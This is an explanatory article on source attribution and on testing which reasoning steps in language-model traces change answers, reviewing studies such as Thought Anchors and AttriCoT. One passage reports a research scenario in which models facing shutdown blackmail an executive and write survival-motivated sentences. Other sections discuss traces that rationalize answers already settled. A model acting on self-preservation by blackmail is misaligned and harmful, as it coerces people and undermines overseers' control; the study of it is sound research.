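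Embedding similarity, in the last row of the table, reached almost as many origins as ContextCite, though it only compares texts and measures nothing about the model. Finding an origin is therefore weak evidence of influence, because a turn can resemble the claim without having caused it. The arrows separate the methods much better, but language models drew the reference graphs. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 100 early graphs and accepted 95. Tang and colleagues state that the graphs aren't the model's internal causal graph.

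GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns in the longer conversations, so the scores describe how a small open model processes that text, not necessarily what influenced GPT-4.1 when it wrote the text. When Tang and colleagues had two of the small models regenerate the conversations, repeated attribution still beat the single pass by a wide margin.

### Errors with a source and errors without one

Attribution is most useful for a wrong claim when the error can be traced to a passage in the source. Tang and colleagues found three patterns among the hallucinated claims in their benchmark, illustrated here with Norvik.

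| Error | What there is to find | Norvik example |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted value | The turn with the correct value | A search result lists two purchases and one set of talks, and the model writes "three purchases" |
| Outdated context | The turn that no longer applied | The user asks about 2019, corrects it to 2020, and the model answers for 2019 |
| Invention | Nothing | No turn mentions a price, and the model writes "$40 million" |

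In a real case of outdated context, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight anyway, and its claim "I have successfully cancelled your flight ticket" traces back to the first request.

With attention as the scoring method, repeated attribution raised the F1 for finding where hallucinated claims came from, from 0.155 to 0.657. It didn't help find the evidence that would have corrected them, where F1 went from 0.296 to 0.281. This makes sense, because the model went wrong by ignoring that evidence. Anyone correcting a claim still has to search for the right value separately. The benchmark contains only 108 hallucinated claims, so the figures are rough.

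Inventions are harder to handle than the table suggests, because Tokengeist always returns a source. Its threshold is relative to the strongest arrow, so that arrow always survives, however weak. For the $40 million, it would return some earlier turn. ContextCite can in principle give every passage a score near 0, but it would do the same for a correct price that the model remembered. "No source" also means only that the log doesn't contain one. For example, when an agent restated company policy, the benchmark's annotators had to treat the claim as sourceless because the transcript left out the policy document.

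### What a citation can certify

Support and use can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations:

| | The source supports the claim | The source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the source | It read "two startups" in the article | It misread the article as listing three purchases |
| The model didn't use the source | It recalled "two startups" and cited a matching article | It invented "$40 million" and cited the article anyway |

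A reader can check whether a source supports a claim by opening the source, if it exists, but can't tell by reading whether the model used it. Testing that requires rerunning the model or examining its log-probabilities or activations, and each of these methods gives only an estimate. The estimate is strongest when editing only the cited passage changes the claim to match. It is weakest when deleting the passage has no effect, because the model could still get the claim from another passage or from memory.

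Combining the two checks helps because a claim is suspect if the sentences that most influenced it don't support it, even if another sentence does. *ContextCite* tested this on 1,000 questions from each of two sets by showing Llama-3-8B only the most influential sentences and asking whether its answer followed from them. The model judged its own answers substantially better this way than when it saw the whole context.

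A system could also label each claim as "from the source" or "from memory", but wrong labels do harm. Abbas and colleagues calculate that if missing a claim from memory is $c$ times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, flagging is worthwhile only when its precision exceeds $1/(1+c)$. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the best precision they reached on any model was 45%. If a miss is five times as bad, a precision of 17% is enough. At that ratio, flagging about a third of Qwen2.5-14B's claims reduced the total harm from errors by 46%, the largest reduction they found.

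## Testing which reasoning steps changed the answer

A model's reasoning trace becomes part of the input to its answer, so an examiner can test a sentence in the trace much like a passage in a source, by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

Suppose the source on Norvik reports the two startup purchases and a third deal that the firm agreed in 2020 and completed in 2021. The source counts a purchase in the year it closes, so the right answer is two. The model reasons in four steps:

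1. The source lists two purchases in 2020.
2. It also mentions a deal agreed in 2020 and completed in 2021.
3. I'll count deals by the year they were agreed.
4. That makes three purchases.

A support check would flag step 4, where the wrong number appears. But the model went wrong in step 3, when it chose a way of counting that made "three" almost inevitable.

### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much a sentence changes the answer by letting the model continue from just before it and from just after it:

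1. Cut the trace just before the sentence, and have the model write 100 fresh rollouts, each with its own answer.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence, and do the same.
3. From the first set, keep only the rollouts that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. They call the result the sentence's counterfactual importance:

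$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of rollouts without the sentence that end in answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share of rollouts with the sentence that do. Suppose that without step 3 of the Norvik trace, half the rollouts end in "three" and half in "two", and that with step 3 the split is 90 to 10. The importance of step 3 is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

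The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Swapping the two distributions would give 0.37, so the direction matters when comparing figures from different papers. The formula gives infinity if any answer appears without the sentence but never with it, so a program has to adjust zero counts.

The third step is needed because the model often writes the same thing again. After "I'll count deals by the year they were agreed", the model will write in nearly every rollout that this makes three, and replacing one such sentence with another doesn't show whether the sentence affected the answer. Bogdan and colleagues treat two sentences as different if the cosine similarity between their embeddings is below 0.8, the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements. So on average about half of the 100 rollouts are kept, and fewer are kept where the context largely determines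 the next sentence.

The importance measure is noisy when there are few rollouts. If a sentence had no effect and both sets of rollouts split evenly between two answers, chance alone would produce an importance of about 0.01 with 100 rollouts in each set, or about 0.06 with 10 surviving replacements. Bogdan and colleagues warn about sentences with fewer than 10 surviving replacements.

The embedding filter is also weak for tracing false claims, because changing a number in a sentence barely changes its embedding. The filter would probably treat "That makes two purchases" as a repeat of "That makes three purchases" and discard it. Using a model to compare meanings, as in semantic entropy, would be a safer way to check whether a replacement is different.

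### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter open reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. A smaller model based on Llama showed the same pattern. Calculations made up about a third of the sentences, but earlier steps largely determined many of them, as in step 4 of the Norvik trace. The choice of problems helps the method, because a sentence can't change the answer much when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

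In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits, so the model multiplied five by four and got 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the front of the number isn't counted.

The chance of a correct answer fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, as the model settled on the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 12 the model raised the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count, which was the cause of the error, but the chance of a correct answer jumped only at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal and working out the number of binary digits from that. The conversion gave 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and so has 19 binary digits. The model pointed out the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the arithmetic,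 and eventually attributed the difference to leading zeros.

Among five of the replacements for sentence 13, the two that proposed converting the number, one of them explicitly to decimal, led to the right answer. The three that led to a wrong answer looked at individual digits or only proposed thinking about the conversion. Stopping the trace after sentence 13 and forcing an answer would not have revealed that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the calculation yet.

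### From one sentence to another

A sentence can change later reasoning as well as the answer. Bogdan and colleagues also measure how much more often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when an earlier sentence is kept than when it is replaced with a different one. In another problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number 488 pages. The sentence giving the difference as 89 raised the chance of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points. That second sentence in turn made the model 32 points more likely to go through every step again.

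The trace still ended in a wrong answer. The model counted 48 page numbers ending in 4, but there are 49, so the correct difference is 90. An examiner who saw only the model's doubt and repeated checks might have trusted the result too much.

Resampling is one of three methods in *Thought Anchors*. Another looks for attention heads, the parts of the network that choose which earlier tokens to read, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and scores each sentence by the attention it gets from them. The last blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions for later sentences change. The rank correlations between the methods are:

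| Methods compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Resampling and attention heads | 0.22 |
| Resampling and blocked attention | 0.20 |
| Attention heads and blocked attention | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues call the correlation between resampling and attention heads weak to moderate. They consider the one between resampling and blocked attention substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Blocking attention is meant to capture only the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. Their correlation rises to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Both correlations are positive in nearly all the traces, so they probably aren't accidental. But at a correlation of 0.2, a sentence near the top of one method's ranking can easily be in the middle of another's,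 and examiners who use different methods will often blame different sentences. The correlations also concern effects on later sentences, so they don't show whether the methods would agree about which sentences affect the final answer.

### Ideas that come back

Resampling replaces a sentence, but the model may express the same idea a little later. If step 3 of the Norvik trace is replaced by a harmless remark, the model might still write "I should go by the signing dates" two sentences further on. Both sets of rollouts would then end in "three", and step 3 would seem unimportant even though the answer depended on its content.

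Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistent an idea is. They resample the text from a sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, repeating until the idea no longer appears or they reach a set limit. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it lasts. They also calculate a second version of counterfactual importance, using only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

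The test used a scenario in which a model runs a company's email, learns that it is about to be shut down, and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. It covered four open models, with 20 traces from each that ended in blackmail. Many of these traces included sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which look like an obvious motive.

With ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence seemed to matter about equally. With the stricter version, sentences about planning the blackmail stood out, while those about survival had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. The survival sentences also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences were more likely a rationalization than a cause of the blackmail, though they don't treat this as definitive evidence about what goes on inside the models.

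The result for planning sentences is less informative because the stricter measure keeps only the rollouts in which nothing like the plan ever appears, and a model that never plans to threaten the executive is unlikely to threaten him. Some of the large effect therefore comes from how the rollouts were selected. Selection matters less for the survival sentences, whose removal changed surprisingly little.

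Resilience is useful for tracing errors. If the model keeps returning to signing dates each time the examiner removes the idea, the cause is probably something before step 3, such as a confusing passage in the source or a tendency learned in training. Correcting the source would then be a better experiment than editing the trace again.

### Explaining one particular trace

Resampling shows what a model tends to do from a given point. To explain why a particular trace contains a particular sentence, Wei and colleagues at IBM Research built AttriCoT. It applies leave-one-out to the trace, deleting one part at a time and scoring each deletion by its effect on the exact wording of what follows.

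AttriCoT divides the prompt into units $x_1, \ldots, x_S$ and the model's output into units $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, usually sentences. For every output unit it sets up a structural equation, which is an equation that predicts what happens when someone changes one of the causes by hand:

$$\log p(y_t) \approx \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t$$

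$I$ is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores of the prompt units and of the earlier output units, and $\gamma$ is a constant. AttriCoT divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in $y_t$, so that long sentences don't get larger scores just for being long.

The program then deletes each unit in turn and runs the network once on the remaining text. Each run returns the log-probability of every later sentence, so $S+T$ runs are enough to score all pairs of units. A linear regression then finds the coefficients.

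Suppose step 4 of the Norvik trace has eight tokens with an average log-probability of −0.20. Deleting step 3 lowers the average to −0.90, so step 3 scores 0.70. Deleting step 1 lowers it to −0.25, so step 1 scores 0.05. Over eight tokens, a drop of 0.70 per token makes step 4 about 270 times less likely.

If AttriCoT deletes only one unit at a time and the regression has no penalty on large coefficients, the regression just returns these differences. It has exactly enough data to determine each coefficient, so it fits perfectly. The regression is useful only when AttriCoT also deletes units in pairs.

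Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting up to 20% of the units before a sentence, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring how far the sentence's log-probability fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve on grade-school mathematics problems. A larger area is better. Models whose names start with DS are versions that DeepSeek trained on its own reasoning traces.

| Model that wrote the trace | AttriCoT | Blocked attention (*Thought Anchors*) | Best ranking by asking a model |
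|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT led the attention method by 3% to 19% here, and the two were nearly tied on logic puzzles. The comparison somewhat favors AttriCoT because the test, like ContextCite's, works by deletion. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling, so the results don't show which better identifies the steps that changed the answer.

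Leave-one-out has the same trouble with restated results in a trace as with duplicate passages in a source, because deleting one copy leaves the others in place. In the base-16 trace, the model wrote 419,430 when it finished the sum, again in the next sentence, and several more times while checking. Deleting pairs could help, but AttriCoT's extended version picks pairs at random. A text of 150 units has 11,175 possible pairs, and the program tries 150 of them, so it has about a 1% chance of testing any given pair. In the grade-school tests, this version improved the scores by less than 1%.

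### One trace and the distribution of traces

Sentences near the end of a trace show most clearly the difference between explaining that trace and explaining what the model tends to do. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to invite job applicants to an interview. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time. But writing that sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. AttriCoT would probably give the sentence a high score, since the model's final "no" repeats it. Both results are right, because the sentence explains the wording of the answer, while the earlier reasoning explains why the model rejected the applicant.

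To find out what did affect the decisions, Macar and colleagues collected 500 traces for each combination of résumé and applicant name and had the model continue once from every sentence, rather than resampling any one trace heavily. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated the average change in the chance of an interview when a sentence from each group appeared. Remarks that a former job was more senior than this one pushed strongly towards rejection, as did mentions of some unrelated strengths, such as speaking both English and Spanish.

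This approach finds reasons that recur across many traces, which is what an employer auditing the model needs. It is less useful to an applicant who wants to know why one trace ended in rejection, because averaging hundreds of traces can hide an unusual step in that one.

### Steps that shift the odds

KL divergence measures how much a sentence changes the distribution of answers, but not in which direction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses advantage, a measure from reinforcement learning. The value of a point in a trace is the probability that a rollout from there ends in a chosen answer, usually the one the trace reached. The advantage of a step is the value just after it minus the value just before it.

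The two measures can disagree sharply. These are invented cases, and the first three assume that none of the fresh rollouts repeats the sentence:

| Effect of the sentence | Advantage | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the trace's answer from 50% to 90%, with one other answer possible | +0.40 | 0.51 |
| Lowers it from 50% to 10% | −0.40 | 0.51 |
| Leaves it at 50%, while two other answers swap 40% and 10% | 0 | 0.42 |
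| The model writes the sentence 90% of the time, and reaches the trace's answer 90% of the time with it and 10% without it | +0.08 | 1.76 |

In the last case the answer depends heavily on the sentence, but the sentence was already almost certain to appear, so writing it barely changes the odds of that answer. Du and colleagues consider the low advantage correct, because an observer learns almost nothing new from the step about where the trace is going. A reader who wants to know what the answer depends on would prefer the other figure, if the ten or so rollouts behind it can be trusted. To find where the model went wrong, the reader should look earlier, at whatever made that sentence so likely.

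Du and colleagues estimate the value at each step from 50 rollouts. For a probability near one half, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.10, so a trace with hundreds of steps will show many jumps of that size by chance. To deal with this, they use a changepoint algorithm, which divides the trace into stretches where the value is roughly constant and pools the rollouts within each stretch. With 20 steps on either side of a jump, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.02. They count a step as consequential if the value changes there and the change has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1.

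In one trace on a competition geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake. The first time it suspected the problem setup, and the chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second time it suspected the coordinates of point A and found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues say the two steps look indistinguishable from their text. That is slightly exaggerated, since only the second questions a specific detail, but models often question details that turn out to be correct.

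Most steps had no measurable effect. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered with its reasoning mode off, about 2% of steps were consequential. In correct answers, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the most likely to be consequential, which broadly agrees with *Thought Anchors*. In wrong answers, the most likely was the step that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model often made up a wrong answer at the end instead of building up to it.

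With the reasoning mode on, 59% of wrong answers became likely gradually and 24% suddenly. Gradual increases are harder for all of these methods to handle. If each of thirty steps raises the chance of a wrong answer by two percentage points, none of them passes a threshold of 10 percentage points, and there may be no single step that caused the error.

### Judging importance from the text alone

Resampling would be unnecessary if a reader could recognize consequential steps from their wording. Du and colleagues tested whether four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, could do this. They prompted each model to rate the advantage of a step from −1 to 1. They also used rollouts on other problems to train versions of the same models, which they call critics, to predict the value of each point.

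Du and colleagues scored the ratings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better than AUROC. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of consequential steps, here roughly 0.02. But a judge can't reach 1 in practice, because the labels are estimates. To get a realistic upper limit, they used the advantages from half the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half.

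| | Steps in correct answers | Steps in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Upper limit from the rollouts | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

Without training, the best judge scored only one ninth to one sixth of the upper limit, depending on the test set. Training helped much more with wrong answers than with correct ones. On familiar types of problem, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% for wrong answers were consequential, close to the limit of about 61%. For correct answers, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a limit of 72%.

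Du and colleagues point out that the good result on wrong answers may be partly a shortcut, since the step that states the final answer is often the consequential one and is easy to recognize. The advantage is also hard to use when nobody yet knows whether the answer is wrong.

A larger judge might do better than these four, but the trained critics hardly improved with size, which suggests that much of the information isn't in the text. A model's chance of recovering from a mistake depends on what that model would write next, which a reader can only guess. Asking a model to rank steps was also usually the weakest of the approaches that Wei and colleagues used in all their tests.

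Judges may still be able to find false statements in a trace, but whether a step is false is a separate question from whether it changed the answer. In the base-16 problem, the model wrote a false 20 and still ended up with 19.

### Searching for the point where a trace went wrong

When an examiner knows the right answer, rollouts can help find the step where a trace went wrong. One rule is to sample 16 rollouts after each step and pick the first step after which at least 90% (15 of the 16) fail. In the Norvik trace, the rule might pick step 3.

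The rule's reliability depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Suppose the model fails 80% of the time from the outset and no step makes things worse. At any given step, there is still a 14% chance that 15 or more of 16 rollouts will fail. Over the first ten steps, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 78%. The examiner should therefore also sample from the start of the trace and look for a clear drop from the success rate there.

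A binary search needs far fewer rollouts than testing every step. The examiner repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining trace and keeps the half where the change must lie, which takes about eight tests for 144 sentences. But the search finds the first fatal step reliably only if the chance of success never recovers after falling, and in the base-16 trace that chance fell for several sentences and then jumped. If a trace recovered from one mistake and later failed for good, the search could stop at the mistake it had recovered from.

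The search may also find a step that contains no false statement. Step 3 of the Norvik trace gives a method that is wrong only because the source uses a different way of counting. To explain the error, an examiner still has to compare the step with the question and the source.

Reasoning traces may fail because the model makes misguided corrections. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) decode predictions from a network's late layers and compare them with those of its final layer. They argue that large differences indicate deeper reasoning. In failed traces, they looked at steps where the difference spiked. The step just before the spike was often correct, and the step at the spike introduced an error, a pattern they call overthinking.

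Sun and colleagues took these spikes only from wrong traces, where errors are common anyway, so the finding doesn't show that a spike signals an error in an ordinary trace. Their detector combines the spikes with other signs and scores the whole trace, not single steps. On traces by a 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.74 for questions that need several facts. For science it was 0.65, lower than the 0.70 that GPT-4o achieved by reading the trace.

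### Editing a premise

An examiner can also replace a step with its opposite and see whether the answer changes accordingly. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a GPT-4o-based agent answer questions, used a model to reverse the logic of the first step in its reasoning, and let the agent continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how similar the new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answers are nearly the same despite a substantial contradiction in the reasoning.

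| Type of question | Share of traces with a violation |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% |
| Science | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 20% |

These figures are shaky. The paper's setup has 500 questions, but its discussion refers to 30 traces, which are too few to produce this table. Shares of 92% and 96% require at least 12 and 23 traces, or 35 in total before counting any for mathematics. The ranking of the three types is still plausible, since a model can recall that humans are warming the climate but has to work out an unfamiliar sum.

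Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is often theatre and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer. The test can't establish that on its own, because the answer also stays the same when the model notices the planted contradiction and uses later steps to correct it, as he reports the agent often did. To distinguish this from ignoring the trace, the examiner has to read the new steps and see whether the model mentions the contradiction. Recovery is especially likely when only the first step is edited, because the model has the whole remaining trace in which to correct it.

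The model would also probably not have written the planted sentence itself, and Macar and colleagues found that this matters. In the blackmail scenario, they tried to change the models' decisions by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some of these by hand or took them from other traces. They got others by resampling the model at the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

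On average, the handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets blackmail disappeared. The model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. A handwritten edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the original step had no effect.

For the Norvik trace, this suggests resampling at step 3 until the model writes something like "I'll count deals by the year they closed", and letting it continue from there. If most of these rollouts end in "two", the choice of counting rule changed the answer. If the model never writes such a sentence in 100 attempts, the examiner can insert one by hand, but the result will mainly show how the model responds to an instruction it would not have written.

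## Whether the answer was settled before the reasoning was written

Changing a reasoning step may have no effect because the model already had its answer when it wrote the step. The rest of the trace can then read like work towards a conclusion the model had already reached. An examiner who wants to know what produced the answer therefore has to find out when the model settled on it, as well as whether the steps are right.

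### Three properties of a trace

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and the steps disclose the factors that influenced it. A trace can have any one of these properties without the others. In the Norvik cases below, the source again reports two purchases and a third deal that the firm agreed to in 2020 and completed in 2021, so the right answer is two.

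| Property the trace has | Norvik case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Its steps are sound | The model remembers that the answer is two and would give it whatever it wrote. Its trace counts the purchases in the source correctly. | The answer doesn't depend on the trace, and the trace leaves out the memory |
| The answer depends on it | The user adds "I think it was three". The trace never mentions this but adopts signing dates, which lead the model to three. | The counting rule is wrong, and the trace leaves out the user's remark |
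| It names what mattered | The user adds the same remark. The model writes "The user thinks it was three, so three", and would have answered three without writing that. | The trace derives nothing, and the answer doesn't depend on it |

Comparing the reasoning steps with the source shows only whether the steps are sound. Testing whether the answer depended on them requires an intervention. To test whether the written reasoning names the factors that influenced the answer, researchers need to know those factors in advance, so they usually plant one.

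### Forcing an answer after each sentence

Truncation tests dependence by stopping the trace early:

1. Split the finished trace into sentences.
2. Keep the first few, insert the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and add an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Record the answer that the model gives.
4. Repeat for every possible stopping point, from no reasoning at all to the full trace.

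Suppose a Norvik trace has ten sentences of equal length. The model answers "three" when stopped after zero or one sentence, "two" after two, "three" again after three, and "two" after four or more. The last change comes at sentence 4, so 60% of the text follows it.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, treated this last change as the point of decision. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows two of these models.

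| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer never changed | Qwen3-4B: text after last change | gpt-oss-20b (high effort): answer never changed | gpt-oss-20b (high effort): text after last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 35.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics | 19.4% | 42.6% | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% | 74.7% | 19.4% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 41.3% | 87.3% | 53.1% |

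The shares of text written after the answer last changed seem to cover only questions on which it changed at least once, since a question with no change would count as 100%. If so, the 41.3% for choosing a tool is based on about 23 of 1,000 questions. On three harder sets of questions, Datta and colleagues found that 32% to 67% of the text came after the last change.

Their headline figures are that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Both seem to come from smoothed data, in which a new answer counts only once it has lasted several sentences. The unsmoothed data in their table gives about 37% and 550 tokens. The averages also combine very different tasks. The answer changed on 2% of the tool questions and 81% of the mathematics questions.

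If the answer changes during a trace, some text always follows the last change, so the share of text after it needs a baseline. When Qwen3-4B's answer to a multiple-choice or mathematics question changed, it changed about nine times on average. Nine changes at random places would leave roughly a tenth of the text after the last one, whereas the observed shares were 36% and 43%. Traces with only one or two changes raise that baseline, but the answers still seem to settle early.

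An unchanged answer can still be a guess. A model that has to pick one of four options names one even if it has no idea, and a quarter of blind guesses would match its final answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore also record the model's confidence. If $p_i$ is the probability of the likeliest first token of the forced answer after $i$ sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

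$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 (the 26-billion-parameter version) on logic puzzles, graduate science questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only questions that the model got wrong without reasoning and on which the full reasoning trace raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5. The shares below therefore exclude questions that the model could answer without reasoning.

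Gemma 4 reached its boundary after 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b reached its boundary after 43% to 68%. Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

Text after the boundary can still be worth generating, because the boundary can be located only once the trace is finished. If the model settles on two purchases and then rereads the source, truncation will show that the rereading did not change the answer. But if the model had miscounted, rereading could have corrected the error.

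### What the later text still does

To test whether the model still uses the later text, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. In one condition, they kept the full trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers before it.

| Numbers altered | Same answer, damage after the boundary | Same answer, damage before the boundary |
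|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

They conclude that the later steps have little to no influence on the answer. The 72% figure doesn't quite fit that conclusion, since altering half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The model evidently uses the later text when it writes the answer, even if it could have answered without it. The comparison also slightly exaggerates the difference between early and late damage, because the traces with early damage ended at the boundary, leaving the model no room to repair it.

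Stopping the reasoning early can shorten it considerably with a small loss of accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect from the activations when the answer was settled. When they stopped gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal, it kept 89% of its full accuracy on one mathematics set and wrote 39% fewer tokens. When they waited for five signals in a row, it kept 98% of its accuracy and wrote 26% fewer tokens. Datta and colleagues used a similar probe with Qwen3-4B, which shortened its output by about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

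Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the point in a chain after which steps stop mattering. They damage one step, delete everything after it, and measure the model's margin, which is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong one. Their measure is the share of the margin that the damage removes:

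$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\text{margin}_{\text{clean}} - \text{margin}_{\text{damaged}}}{|\text{margin}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If damage to a step lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the step scores 75. If the damage raises the margin to 6, the step scores −50, meaning the model's confidence in the right answer increased. The step with the highest average score is the "reasoning horizon", which the paper places at 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. The table shows where it fell for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

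| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Symbolic logic | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70% and 85%. Two of the horizons on symbolic logic are at the last step, so no decay follows them. Gemma 2 solved none of the bracket problems, which makes its horizon there hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't distinguish a step the model ignores from one it could do without because the earlier steps were enough.

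Their most striking result is Gemma 2's average score of −52.5 on symbolic logic, where it answered 99% of the questions correctly. They conclude that the trace distracts the model from an answer it already has. The way they edited the trace could also contribute. One edit changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", which might push a model towards "False" on questions where "False" is right.

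### Looking for the answer inside the network

Truncation makes the model answer at a moment when it would have gone on reasoning. The logit lens avoids this by reading a provisional answer from the network's middle layers. A network passes each token's activations through a stack of layers and turns the last layer's output into next-token probabilities. The lens applies that final conversion to an earlier layer $\ell$:

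$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ denotes the activations after layer $\ell$, $\text{norm}$ rescales them, the matrix $W_U$ gives each vocabulary token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the lens at the end of each reasoning step in nine open models, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning and science. They count a model as committed when the lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and they check whether that answer already appears in the trace. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 91.6% for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a test of specialist knowledge to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task.

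Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was a step where the trace continues but the lens reading barely changes. They interpret these steps as text the model wrote after its answer was already settled.

However, the definition also covers steps where the trace has already stated the answer and the lens reading stays low. That could easily happen, because the lens predicts the next token, and the next token after a finished step is usually the start of another sentence. In 85% of these cases, the model did not meet the study's criterion for early commitment, which requires the lens reading to lock onto the answer at least two steps before the trace states it. The 58.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models had the answer before they wrote it.

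Replacing text gives better evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced steps that fitted only this type, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Much of this text therefore did not affect the answer, whatever the lens readings mean.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) apply the lens to the question's tokens. A token's activations depend only on what comes before it, so an answer that the lens finds there can't have come from the reasoning. They gave 400 questions to Gemma 3 4B with an instruction to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if it was the lens's top word at any layer of any token before the reasoning started. As a control, they looked for a plausible wrong answer in the same way. They also used a second lens, the J-lens, which adjusts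 for what later layers do on average.

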